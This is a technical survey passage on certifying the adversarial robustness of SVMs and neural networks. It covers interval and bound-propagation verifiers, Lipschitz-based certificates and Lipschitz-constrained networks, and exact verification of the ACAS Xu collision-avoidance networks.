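Ranzato and Zanella compared SAVer's results with those of DeepPoly, a verifier for neural networks that Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) introduced in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*. DeepPoly sets upper and lower limits on each hidden unit as linear functions of the previous layer, then traces these limits back to the pixels. For example, if a ReLU unit's weighted sum could lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the upper limit is a straight line that rises from 0 at a sum of −1 to 1 at a sum of 1. At a sum of 0, this line allows outputs up to 0.5 although the true output is 0, and such errors can build up from layer to layer.

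The comparison used the first 100 MNIST test images and two six-layer networks. One had 610 ReLU units and was trained in the ordinary way. The other had 3,010 units that used a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function, instead of ReLU, and its training included adversarial examples. The table gives the share of correctly classified images that each verifier proved robust.

| L∞ radius | ReLU network, ordinary training | Sigmoid network, adversarial training | SVM, degree 9 | SVM, Gaussian |
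|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.010 | 95% | 98% | 98.9% | 100% |
| 0.015 | 75% | 97% | 98.9% | 100% |
| 0.020 | 50% | 95% | 97.8% | 100% |
| 0.025 | 25% | 92% | 97.8% | 100% |
| 0.030 | 10% | 80% | 96.7% | 100% |

Most of the network figures are approximate because Ranzato and Zanella read them off charts, but Singh and colleagues state the 80% in their text. The degree-9 SVM's percentages are possible only if they were calculated from 90 to 92 images, which suggests it misclassified eight to ten of the hundred. Its certified accuracy at radius 0.03 would then be 87% to 89%.

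Each percentage in the table depends on both how robust the classifier is and how much of that robustness the verifier can prove, so the table doesn't show that SVMs are easier to prove robust than neural networks. Because SAVer is sound, the 100% for the Gaussian SVM means that the classifier is robust on every image tested. The 10% for the ReLU network could mean that the other 90% of images are vulnerable, or that DeepPoly's bounds were too loose.

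Singh and colleagues show that the share of images proved robust can depend heavily on the verifier, even when the network's weights stay the same. On a sigmoid network at radius 0.03, DeepPoly proved 80% of images robust, while an earlier verifier, DeepZ, proved 23%. On a similar network with tanh in place of sigmoid, DeepPoly proved 94% at radius 0.015 and DeepZ proved 1%.

The number of images that can be proved robust also depends on the network. *Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that DeepPoly proved two of 100 images robust at radius 0.03 for an MNIST network with nine layers of 200 units, but 49 for a network with six layers of 500. The second network has more units, but its fewer layers may have made robustness easier to prove.

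Training can have an even larger effect. For two convolutional networks with 34,688 and 88,500 hidden units, Singh and colleagues proved 97% of images robust at radius 0.1, more than three times the largest radius in the table. Both networks were trained with DiffAI, which penalises the worst case a verifier computes. They appear in the same paper as the two networks in the table, but Ranzato and Zanella did not include them. Once they are included, the comparison no longer favours SVMs as a class.

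The Gaussian SVM seems more robust than an ordinary network, but by less than the table suggests. *PRIMA* (2021) describes a verifier that bounds groups of hidden units together, and tests it on an ordinary ReLU network with five layers of 100 units, at radius 0.026. The network classified 960 of 1,000 test images correctly, and the verifier proved 510 of those robust. Attacks succeeded on 118, so at most 842 (88%) were robust. If the small network in the table is similar, most of the gap between 100% and 10% comes from the limits of the verifier.

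SVMs may have an advantage because they are shallow. A kernel SVM computes its score with a single layer of nonlinear units, so approximation errors have less opportunity to compound than in a six-layer network. But a neural network with one hidden layer would share this advantage.

### What later verifiers prove on MNIST

Verifiers for neural networks have improved a good deal since 2019. Many now use branch and bound. When the bounds are too loose to settle a case, the verifier splits it according to whether a chosen ReLU unit is on or off. Once it has split every unit, the bounds are exact, so the method is complete.

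*Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) compares several such tools on the first 1,000 MNIST test images. For a small convolutional network at radius 0.12, the best certified accuracy was 73.2%, and attacks succeeded on every other image that the network had classified correctly. The network's robust accuracy on these images is therefore known exactly, at a radius four times the largest in Ranzato and Zanella's table. The figure is also exact for a larger network, at 78.6% for radius 0.30. The problem is not solved in general, because for a third network at radius 0.18 the best tool certified 19.2% of images, while attacks left open the possibility that 37.3% were robust.

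The survey *SoK* (2020) puts the practical limit for complete verification at about 10,000 hidden units and six layers for ordinarily trained networks. The limit rises to about 100,000 units for networks trained in a way that makes proofs easier, and a proof takes several minutes.

Smooth units have been harder to verify. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) lists results for eight sigmoid and tanh networks on 100 MNIST images each. DeepPoly proved between 16 and 43 images robust, depending on the network, and PRIMA proved between 30 and 73. Attacks failed on between 92 and 99 images. Gaussian and polynomial kernels are also curved, so proofs about SVMs that use them face the same difficulty.

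### Why exact verification is hard for polynomial kernels

SAVer and DeepPoly both compute limits that may be loose. For a linear SVM, one could simply compute the minimum score. With a degree-2 kernel, the score is a quadratic function that in general curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. The toy score, for example, curves downwards in x₁ and upwards in x₂. Minimising such a function over a box is a non-convex problem, because a point can be the lowest in its neighbourhood without being the lowest in the box.

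Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan (2019), in *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization*, explain that checking a given degree-2 classifier around a single input is NP-hard under L∞ distance. A special case shows why. Take a network of points joined by m lines, give each point an input xᵢ, and let the score be

t + the sum of xᵢxⱼ over all pairs of points joined by a line

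where t is a positive constant. The origin has score t and belongs to class +1. Let every input vary between −1 and 1. The score is linear in each input separately, so its minimum lies at a corner of the box, where every input is +1 or −1. Each corner divides the points into two groups. A line contributes −1 if it connects the groups and +1 if it stays within one, so the sum is m minus twice the number of connecting lines. The classifier is therefore robust at the origin exactly when no division has (m + t)/2 or more connecting lines. Finding the division with the most connecting lines is a classic NP-hard problem called "maximum cut". A fast, complete verifier for all degree-2 SVMs would solve it.

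The difficulty of exact verification depends on the shape of the region. A quadratic score can be minimised exactly in polynomial time over an L2 ball, even if it is non-convex, but minimising a non-convex quadratic over a box is NP-hard in general. Exact verification of ReLU networks is also NP-hard.

Awasthi and colleagues give an efficient approximation for degree 2. They replace the change to each pixel, zᵢ, with a vector uᵢ of length at most δ, and each product zᵢzⱼ with the dot product uᵢ·uⱼ, which makes the problem convex. The approximation still allows every possible change to the image, along with many impossible ones, so it may overstate the danger but cannot understate it. If the worst case it finds leaves the class unchanged, the SVM is robust within δ.

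Otherwise, the algorithm turns the vectors back into pixel changes with the help of random numbers. With high probability it either proves robustness within δ or finds an adversarial example within Cδ√(log n), where C is a constant. For 784 pixels, √(log n) is about 2.6. A much better factor seems unlikely, because it would also improve on the best known algorithm for a well-studied optimisation problem. (The paper separately proves that it is hard to learn a robust degree-2 classifier. That takes a separate argument, since a classifier that is hard to check may have an equally good alternative that is easy to check.)

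NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and ordinary image classifiers may be much easier to verify. *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks* (2022) covers neural networks whose scores are polynomials in the pixels. Its method adds to the score a correction that is zero at the corners of the box, negative inside, and just large enough to make the sum convex. The minimum of the sum is easy to find and cannot exceed the true minimum of the score. In the toy example, the correction 0.0664[(x₁ − 4)(x₁ − 6) + x₂(x₂ − 2)] gives a lower bound of about 0.8, close to the true minimum of 0.89. If the bound is too loose, the verifier splits the box and tries again.

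On an MNIST network of order 4 at radius 0.026, this method certified 92.9% of images, while intervals certified none. Attacks showed that the true figure was at most 94.8%. The certified accuracy is slightly higher than the degree-9 SVM's, though at a slightly smaller radius. Polynomial scores can therefore be as provable in a neural network as in an SVM.

### The Lagrangian dual method

Liu and colleagues aim to improve on SAVer for nonlinear kernels. They rewrite the SVM as a network, then treat robustness as the problem of minimising the score subject to equations that define each hidden unit in terms of the units before it. A polynomial SVM has one weighted sum zᵢ = xᵢ·x for each support vector.

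The method replaces these equations with penalty terms. For each support vector it adds λᵢ(xᵢ·x − zᵢ) to the score, where λᵢ is a number called a "Lagrange multiplier". The problem then splits into small parts, each with a single variable to search over an interval. When the equations hold, the added terms are zero, so every genuine input keeps its original score. The minimum of the new problem therefore can't exceed the true minimum, whatever the multipliers. An optimiser can search for multipliers that give a tighter lower bound, and the proof is valid even if the search stops early.

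In the toy example, setting every λᵢ to zero gives the interval result, −9.23. Setting each one to the slope of its squared term at the centre of the square gives the corrected affine result, about 0.13. The best choice of multipliers gives about 0.3. For this SVM, intervals and affine forms both correspond to particular choices of multipliers, so the dual method can do at least as well as either.

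With a Gaussian kernel, SAVer replaces each exponential with the line that fits it best on its own, whereas the dual method's multipliers can be adjusted to suit the whole sum. SAVer scored 100% on the Gaussian SVM in the DeepPoly comparison, so no method could have done better there, but that test used only the first 100 MNIST test images and no radius above 0.03. The dual method still handles the support vectors one at a time, and its best limit in the toy example is only about half the 0.66 that plain intervals give after the squares are multiplied out.

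## One robustness theorem applied to kernel machines and to neural networks

Hein and Andriushchenko's exact radius for linear classifiers is a special case of a theorem that also covers kernel machines and neural networks. A kernel machine is any classifier whose scores have the same form as a kernel SVM's, whatever loss function it was trained with. The theorem requires only that every score be a smooth function of the input. It therefore allows a fairer comparison of kernel machines and neural networks than the one between SAVer and DeepPoly, which used a different verifier for each.

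### A safe distance from the steepest slope

Someone who stands 10 metres above sea level, on land that never rises by more than half a metre per metre, is at least 20 metres from the sea. The theorem applies the same reasoning to the gap between two scores. Let c be the class with the highest score at x, and let gⱼ = f_c − fⱼ be its lead over another class j. Choose a distance R, and let Sⱼ be the steepest slope of gⱼ anywhere within R of x. Then no change to the input can alter the class if it is shorter than R and also shorter than

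gⱼ(x) / Sⱼ

for every other class j.

The proof follows the lead along the straight line from x to x + δ. The lead changes at a rate equal to the dot product of its gradient with the direction of travel. The gradient's length is at most Sⱼ inside the ball, so over the whole line the lead falls by at most Sⱼ times the length of δ. (For distances other than L2, the gradient's length is measured in the dual norm.) If δ is shorter than gⱼ(x)/Sⱼ, some of the lead remains. The guarantee can never exceed R because the line has to stay inside the ball, and the bound on the gradient may not hold outside it.

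A Lipschitz constant is an upper limit on how much a function's output can change per unit of input distance. Hein and Andriushchenko call Sⱼ the local cross-Lipschitz constant. "Local" means that it covers only the ball around x, and "cross" means that it applies to the difference between two scores. Both restrictions tighten the guarantee. If two scores rise together with a slope of 10 in the same direction, their difference is flat, but adding their separate slopes would give a limit of 20. The local restriction helps because a good classifier is nearly flat inside each class and steep at the borders, so a limit that holds over the whole input space is higher than necessary for inputs far from a border.

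The toy SVM with the kernel (x·y)² shows how to choose R. It has only two classes, so its single score, about 1.64 at the point (5, 1), takes the place of the lead. Within L2 distance R of that point, the steepest slope is about 0.678 + 0.133R. Increasing R raises the limit on the certified radius, but it also brings in steeper slopes. The best choice is the R that equals 1.64/(0.678 + 0.133R), which gives a certified radius of about 1.79. This is almost nine tenths of the true distance to the nearest point with a score of zero, which is about 2.02.

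### Bounding the slope

A little algebra gives the steepest slope exactly when there are two inputs, but finding it with 784 is a hard optimisation problem. Hein and Andriushchenko therefore compute an upper limit on the slope for each kind of classifier under L2 distance.

For a Gaussian kernel machine, the gradient of the lead at a point y is

−2γ Σ βᵢ k(xᵢ, y)(y − xᵢ)

where βᵢ is the difference between the weights that training image i has in the two scores. Squaring the length of this vector produces a double sum over pairs of training images. The term for images i and j contains the dot product (y − xᵢ)·(y − xⱼ) and the kernel values k(xᵢ, y) and k(xⱼ, y). Simple formulas give the highest and lowest values that the dot product and the product of the two kernel values can reach within the ball. The method takes the worst combination for each pair and adds up the results.

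For a network with one hidden layer, the gradient of the lead is

Σ βᵣ σ′(uᵣ·y) uᵣ

where uᵣ holds the input weights of hidden unit r, βᵣ is the difference between its two output weights, and σ′ is the slope of the function that the unit applies to its weighted sum. Since the theorem needs smooth scores, Hein and Andriushchenko replace ReLU with a rounded version, ln(1 + e^(10z))/10, whose slope rises steadily from 0 to 1. Within the ball, uᵣ·y stays between uᵣ·x − R‖uᵣ‖ and uᵣ·x + R‖uᵣ‖, so σ′ stays between its values at those two ends. The squared length is again a double sum, this time over pairs of hidden units, and the method again takes the worst case for each pair.

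Both limits are too high because the pairs reach their worst cases at different points y, which is also why interval arithmetic fails on kernel SVMs. The problem is probably worse for the kernel machine. In the network, each unit's direction uᵣ is fixed and only one number between 0 and 1 varies, whereas in the kernel machine the direction y − xᵢ varies too.

The kernel machine also takes more computation to certify. Hein and Andriushchenko's network has 1,024 hidden units, which make about a million pairs. Their kernel machine was trained on 60,000 MNIST images, which make 3.6 billion pairs if all of them keep a weight. The sum must be recomputed for every rival class and every value of R tried in the search. For this reason, Hein and Andriushchenko calculated the kernel guarantees only for the best parameter settings.

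A second hidden layer would remove the network's advantage. An input affects the score along every path through the network, and each path contributes a product of weights and unit slopes. With two hidden layers of 1,024 units, there are about a million paths from the first layer to the output, and so about a trillion pairs of paths. A third layer of the same size would raise the number of pairs to about 10¹⁸. Hein and Andriushchenko also trained residual networks with 32 layers, but could report only the results of attacks on them.

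### What the theorem proved about images

The experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. To see how much the local limit helps, Hein and Andriushchenko also computed a global limit for each network by multiplying the length of the output-weight difference by the largest factor by which the hidden weights can stretch any vector. On MNIST, the global guarantee averaged 69% of the local one for a network trained without regularisation. On CIFAR-10, it averaged between 13% and 24%, depending on the training method. The claim that local guarantees are up to eight times better comes from the 13% figure.

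They also proposed a training penalty, the average squared slope of the score differences at the training images. Training a kernel machine with this penalty is still a convex problem. On MNIST, the penalty improved the networks' guarantees with little or no loss of accuracy, but on CIFAR-10 the guarantees did not clearly improve.

The kernel machines received weaker guarantees than the networks, but they may well have been more robust. The paper suggests that the guarantees were weaker most likely because the bound is loose, and its attacks support this explanation. In one example, fooling the networks took L2 changes of 1.1 to 2.6, and fooling the kernel machine trained with the new penalty took a larger change than any of these. In several other examples, the altered image that fooled a kernel machine resembled the new class, while the one that fooled a network still clearly showed the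 original digit.

With the same theorem, the calculation was slower and the certified radius smaller for the kernel machine than for a network with one hidden layer. This counts against the idea that an SVM's form makes it provable. But Hein and Andriushchenko expected that better bounds for kernel machines were possible, and one simple bound does use the kernel's structure.

### A bound from the kernel's own geometry

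Let Φ be the map that takes inputs to the kernel's larger space, where the SVM is linear, with score w·Φ(x) − b. When the input moves from x to x′, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the change in score to ‖w‖ times the distance between Φ(x) and Φ(x′). The square of that distance is

k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′)

For a Gaussian kernel the first two terms are 1. If x′ is at L2 distance r from x, the score can therefore change by at most

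‖w‖ √(2 − 2e^(−γr²))

Suppose ‖w‖ = 5, γ = 0.5 and the score at x is 1. The predicted class cannot change as long as 5√(2 − 2e^(−0.5r²)) is less than 1, which holds for r up to about 0.20. The formula also implies a global Lipschitz constant of ‖w‖√(2γ), which is 5 here, and dividing the score by it gives almost the same radius. Computing ‖w‖ takes one sum over pairs of support vectors, and after that, certifying a new image requires computing only its score.

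SVM training already penalises ‖w‖, so it needs no changes or added penalty on slopes. Hein and Andriushchenko's global limit for a network is a product of the same kind, but ordinary network training lets both factors grow.

Xu and colleagues published a stronger form of this relation. They stated that the most an opponent could raise the score by moving the input a distance c was equal to the most the opponent could raise it by moving Φ(x) a distance √(2 − 2e^(−γc²)) in the larger space. Forghani and Sadoghi Yazdi (2013) gave a counterexample in *Comment on "robustness and regularization of support vector machines"*. Let w = Φ(x), so that the score is highest at x. Moving the input cannot raise the score, but moving freely in the larger space can, because the Gaussian kernel maps every input to a vector of length 1 and most points in the larger space correspond to no input. The error does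 not affect Xu and colleagues' other results, and a certificate needs only the upper limit, which remains valid.

The same example shows how loose that limit can be. With γ = 0.5, moving the input by 0.2 lowers the score from 1 to about 0.98, while the formula allows a change of 0.2, about ten times as much. The score is almost flat near its peak, and a global limit cannot take account of that.

The formula does not include the number of inputs, but that number can affect the radius through ‖w‖. If the average squared difference between two images is 0.1 per pixel, the squared distance between two 784-pixel images is about 78. With γ = 0.5 the kernel value is then about 10⁻¹⁷, so each image is similar only to itself. To give every training image a score of 1 or −1, the SVM must assign each one a weight of about 1, which makes ‖w‖² roughly the number of training images. With 60,000 of them,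 ‖w‖ is about 245 and the certified radius at a score of 1 shrinks to 0.004. A smaller γ makes different images similar again, and the radius grows if the SVM can then separate the classes with a small ‖w‖. The radius is also an L2 distance, so if all 784 pixels may change at once, a radius of 0.20 allows each of them to change by only 0.007, or less than two of 256 grey levels.

### Kernel machines under attack

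The kernel machines in Hein and Andriushchenko's examples were hard to fool. In a much larger study, *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (November 2026), Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues tested whether this is true in general by attacking kernel machines and neural networks on five image and three tabular data sets. They conclude that kernel machines are naturally more robust than networks, but state that they offer no theoretical guarantee of this.

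The table gives the percentage of test images that each classifier still labelled correctly under attack, for three sets of 28 × 28 images: FashionMNIST, KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and QMNIST (an extended version of MNIST). LeNet is a small convolutional network and WideResNet is a far larger one. The kernel machine uses ridge regression, which minimises squared error, with the Laplacian kernel e^(−‖x − y‖/σ), whose peak is sharp rather than rounded like the Gaussian's.

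| Data set | Largest change to any pixel | WideResNet | LeNet | Kernel machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | none | 93.6 | 90.5 | 90.3 |
| FashionMNIST | 8/255 | 0.02 | 26.9 | 66.3 |
| FashionMNIST | 20/255 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 30.4 |
| KMNIST | none | 98.6 | 95.5 | 92.6 |
| KMNIST | 8/255 | 95.0 | 87.3 | 86.7 |
| KMNIST | 20/255 | 30.7 | 57.6 | 69.5 |
| QMNIST | none | 99.5 | 98.9 | 98.2 |
| QMNIST | 8/255 | 98.3 | 96.4 | 96.5 |
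| QMNIST | 20/255 | 75.9 | 79.7 | 89.6 |

On FashionMNIST, the kernel machine is far ahead of both networks. On the two handwriting datasets, it beats both only under large changes, and at 8/255 the WideResNet leads by eight points on KMNIST. So the paper overstates its results when it calls kernel machines "consistently more robust" than ordinarily trained networks. On CIFAR-10, LeNet matched the kernel machines under L2 attacks and beat them under L∞ attacks.

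Kernel machines can differ more from each other than from neural networks. On KMNIST at 40/255, a Gaussian kernel machine trained with the logistic loss kept 73.4% accuracy, while a Gaussian SVM kept 16.2%. A LeNet trained on adversarial examples kept 28.0%. The two kernel machines have the same formula, so the gap between them must come from the loss function and the parameter settings.

All these percentages are upper limits on the true robust accuracy, because they come from attacks. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their main attacks were developed against neural networks and may overestimate the robustness of kernel machines, although they think this unlikely. They checked with a second attack that does not use gradients, and it was weaker than the first against most models. The exception was a fast approximation of Laplacian kernel machines, which had looked robust only because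 the first attack relied on its misleading gradients.

The Laplacian kernel also shows that robustness under attack can differ widely from provable robustness. In the ridge-regression experiments, it seemed more robust than the Gaussian kernel. But the kernel-norm bound for the Laplacian uses e^(−r/σ) in place of the Gaussian's e^(−γr²), and e^(−r/σ) falls faster near r = 0. With ‖w‖ = 5, a score of 1 and σ = 1, the certified radius is therefore only about 0.02, a tenth of the Gaussian's.

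The paper's mathematical results concern training. The aim is to train kernel machines against the worst change within a distance ε. The method approximates that worst case by adding to the loss a term proportional to ε and to the slope of the scores at each training image. This term resembles Hein and Andriushchenko's penalty. The first proposition shows that, for two classes, the best classifier is a sum of kernels centred on the training images plus a sum of the kernels' slopes. The second covers several classes and reduces the number of coefficients to be fitted, from 471 million to 48 million for 60,000 images of 784 pixels in ten classes. Neither proposition gives a safe distance around any input, and the first-order approximation is accurate only for small ε. Training on ten classes took about a day on one graphics processor, compared with 15 minutes for adversarial training of a fully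 connected network.

### Deep networks with a built-in limit

Hein and Andriushchenko thought global Lipschitz constants were obviously too coarse to give useful guarantees for deep networks, and for ordinary training they were right. *LiST* (2026) notes that computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, and the usual substitute is to multiply the constants of the layers. If each layer can double a distance, the product for twenty layers is about a million, which makes any certified radius negligible.

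Later researchers avoided this problem by designing networks in which no layer can increase a distance. The product is then 1 at any depth. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial, explain that such a network certifies an input during an ordinary prediction, with no separate verifier. If M is the lead of the highest score over the second highest, the certified L2 radius is

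M / √2

The √2 appears because an attacker can lower one score while raising the other. This is the global version of Hein and Andriushchenko's theorem, with a slope limit fixed before training.

Most designs use orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. A matrix that merely shrank everything would also satisfy the limit, but it would shrink M as well. Brau and colleagues sort the methods for keeping matrices orthogonal into three families:

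- A penalty on ‖WᵀW − I‖² during training pulls each weight matrix W towards orthogonality without quite guaranteeing it.
- A formula such as W = exp(θ − θᵀ) yields an orthogonal matrix for any θ, so training can adjust θ freely.
- The training algorithm itself can move along the set of orthogonal matrices and never leave it.

The limit alone doesn't produce useful certificates, because a network could satisfy it and still have tiny leads, so training has to enlarge them. A common loss for this is max(0, √2ε − M), where M is now the lead of the correct class over its closest rival and ε is the desired radius. This is the SVM's hinge loss applied to a deep network, and as in a linear SVM, a wide margin becomes a certified distance. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer network has a lead of 10.2, but that lead falls to zero within a distance of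 about 0.07. The distance-limited network has a lead of only about 0.34 but a certified radius of 0.24.

The limit does not rule out accurate classifiers in principle either, although it still reduces accuracy in practice. For two classes, the signed distance to the decision boundary never changes faster than the input moves, and its sign gives the same labels as the original classifier. A network that computed this function would give the exact safe distance for every input.

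*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the highest certified accuracies of this kind. Its network uses the third method and replaces ReLU, which discards differences between negative numbers, with absolute values. The paper proves that a convolution on a single channel, with wrap-around edges, preserves all distances only if it shifts the image and perhaps reverses its sign, so the network mixes neighbouring pixels by shifting parts of the data instead of using convolutions.

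The table compares it with BRONet, the strongest comparable network of 2025, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Both networks also trained on artificially generated images. The last three columns give certified accuracy at three L2 radii, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Data set | Network | Accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet (2025) | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
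| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt (2026) | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet (2025) | 61.6% | 49.1% | 37.7% | 27.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt (2026) | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |

The improvement at the larger radii is small given that LipNeXt has 512 million parameters here and BRONet has 68 million. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, a LipNeXt with two billion parameters reached 57.0% accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. Hu and colleagues trained it without generated images. BRONet's certified accuracy at that radius had been 40.7% with generated images and 37.6% without them. At a radius of 1, LipNeXt's certified accuracy was 22.4%, up from 14.2% for an earlier network.

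These proofs cover networks with thousands of times more parameters than any kernel machine here has support vectors, but the radii are small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. An L2 radius of 36/255 allows a change of 36 levels to one value or about 0.65 of a level to all of them at once, and a radius of 108/255 allows just under two levels to all of them.

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) ranks distance-limited networks and randomised smoothing as the best current methods for L2 robustness. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a majority vote. Brau and colleagues point out that it also relies on a Lipschitz constant: after a suitable rescaling, the share of votes for a class changes at a rate of at most 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. This bound holds for any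 classifier, so the method works on SVMs as well as networks. Because the votes are a random sample, the guarantee holds only with high probability.

Transformers, the architecture behind language models, fit this approach poorly. Their attention layers multiply the input by weights that depend on the input, so the slope has no upper limit. One remedy replaces the dot product inside attention with a negative squared distance, which turns each attention weight into a normalised Gaussian kernel. This restores an upper limit, but the limit loosens as the input sequence gets longer. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

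## The ACAS Xu aircraft networks: safety rules over five inputs

The guarantees so far concern small changes to one particular input. A system that keeps aircraft apart needs a different kind of guarantee, such as never reporting a clear path when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. A rule like this covers a whole region of the input space, including situations that nobody has recorded. Unlike local robustness, it also specifies which answers are acceptable.

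ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers first stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which was worryingly large for certified aircraft hardware, so they explored neural networks as a replacement. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove that a prototype obeys safety rules. The prototype consists of 45 networks that together take up less than 3 MB.

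Seven measurements describe an encounter with another aircraft, the "intruder". Two of them select the network: the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine possible values) and the previous advice (five). The network receives the other five as inputs:

- the distance to the intruder
- the direction in which the intruder lies
- the direction in which the intruder is heading
- the aircraft's own speed
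- the intruder's speed

Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units each and five outputs. The outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" (no alert), a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn. Unlike the classifiers described earlier, the system selects the option with the lowest score.

Katz and colleagues wrote ten rules. Rule 1 requires the score for "clear of conflict" to be at most 1,500 when the intruder is at least 55,948 feet (17 km) away and much slower than the aircraft. Rule 3 forbids "clear of conflict" when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet straight ahead and approaching. Rule 7 forbids strong turns while the vertical separation is large, and covers every direction, every heading and all distances up to 60,760 feet. An earlier certification effort had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, which left gaps between the tested points.

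### How an exact verifier works

A verifier looks for a counterexample, meaning an input in the region for which the output breaks the rule. If it can show that none exists, the rule holds. A network with one input and two hidden units is enough to show the main methods. The task is to prove that

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) ≤ 0.5 for every x between −1 and 1

The left side is 0 up to x = 0, rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and stays there, so the claim is true with no margin.

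The most direct method is to try every pattern of on and off units. The network is linear within a given pattern, so the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear equations and inequalities, can search each pattern for a counterexample. Two units have only four patterns, but each additional unit doubles the number.

Reluplex, whose name combines "ReLU" and "simplex", avoids most of this splitting by letting its trial solution break the ReLU rule temporarily. It gives each hidden unit one variable for its input sum and another for its output, and initially treats them as unrelated. Suppose it searches for an x at which the difference is at least 0.6. It starts with everything at zero and raises the first unit's output to 0.6. The unit's input is still zero, so Reluplex sets x to 0.6 to match. The second unit's input is now 0.1, so its output must also rise to 0.1, and the difference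 falls to 0.5. Raising the first output to 0.7 starts another round of repairs.

After five repairs to the same unit, Reluplex splits on it. If the first unit is off, its output is 0 and the difference cannot be positive. If it is on, its output is x, and a difference of 0.6 requires x to be at least 0.6. The second unit must then be on too, which makes the difference exactly 0.5. Both cases contradict the assumption, so no such x exists. Reluplex had to split on only one of the two units, because tighter limits on x determined whether the other was on or off. In the aircraft networks, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the units was enough to determine the rest.

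Newer verifiers rely less on searching for exact solutions and more on computing good upper limits. Interval arithmetic gives the crudest limit. The first ReLU lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so their difference is at most 1.

A linear relaxation replaces each ReLU with straight lines above and below it. Between x = −1 and x = 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the line (x + 1)/2. ReLU(x − 0.5) never falls below 0 or below x − 0.5. The difference is therefore at most

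(x + 1)/2 − max(0, x − 0.5)

which reaches its highest value, 0.75, at x = 0.5. This is the best limit that a linear relaxation of the separate units can give.

Computing that limit for a large network means solving a large linear program. Bound propagation is faster because it keeps only one line on each side of each unit and passes the lines back through the layers by multiplication. For the lower side of the second unit it can use α(x − 0.5), with any slope α from 0 to 1. The limit is then the highest value of

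(x + 1)/2 − α(x − 0.5)

The limit is 1 with α = 0 and 1.5 with α = 1. With α = ½ the two x terms cancel and leave 0.75, which is as good as the full relaxation. DeepPoly chooses its slopes by a fixed rule, which here gives α = 0 and a limit no better than the interval one. The verifier α,β-CROWN instead adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent. Any permitted slope gives a valid limit, as any Lagrange multiplier does for an SVM.

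A limit of 0.75 still does not prove the claim, so branch and bound splits the problem at x = 0. For negative x, both units output 0, so the difference is 0. For positive x, the first unit outputs exactly x. Using the line x − 0.5 as a lower bound on the second unit's output limits the difference to x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5, which completes the proof.

Present tools differ mainly in how they split and what they do with the pieces. NeuralSAT records combinations of splits that led to a contradiction, so it doesn't try them again. PyRAT can split the input ranges instead of the units when the network is small. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe an addition to α,β-CROWN that also discards the parts of a piece that can't contain a counterexample. This addition cut the running time by more than half on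 one set of control problems.

### From days to seconds

Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple problems involving two of the networks, with a limit of four hours for each problem. CVC4 and Z3 solved none. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three within about a second but ran out of time whenever it had to split a problem into cases. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each.

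The ten rules took far longer. The 41 successful proofs of rule 1 took about 110 hours in total, and rule 6 took 50 hours for a single network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, can now settle all 186 of the competition's ACAS Xu cases within 116 seconds each. These cases cover rules 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six rules on one network each. The tools proved the rule in 139 cases and found a counterexample in 47.

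The table compares the two sets of results. Ladner and colleagues do not break the totals down by rule, so the last column relies on the order of the cases in their list of running times.

| Rule | Situation | Required output | Reluplex, 2017 | Competition, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder | Score for "clear of conflict" at most 1,500 | Proved for 41 of 45 networks, no answer for 4 | Proved for all 45 |
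| 2 | Same as rule 1 | "Clear of conflict" does not have the worst score | False for 35 of 36 | False for 39 of 45 |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead, approaching | An alert | Proved for all 42 | False for 3 of 45 |
| 4 | Slower intruder straight ahead, flying the same way | An alert | Proved for all 42 | False for 3 of 45 |
| 5 | Near intruder approaching from the left | Strong right | Proved | Proved |
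| 6 | Intruder far away | Clear of conflict | Proved | Proved |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | No strong turn | No answer | False |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advice weak left | Clear of conflict or weak left | False | False |
| 9 | Nearby intruder, previous advice weak right | Strong left | Proved | Proved |
| 10 | Intruder far away, other conditions than rule 6 | Clear of conflict | Proved | Proved |

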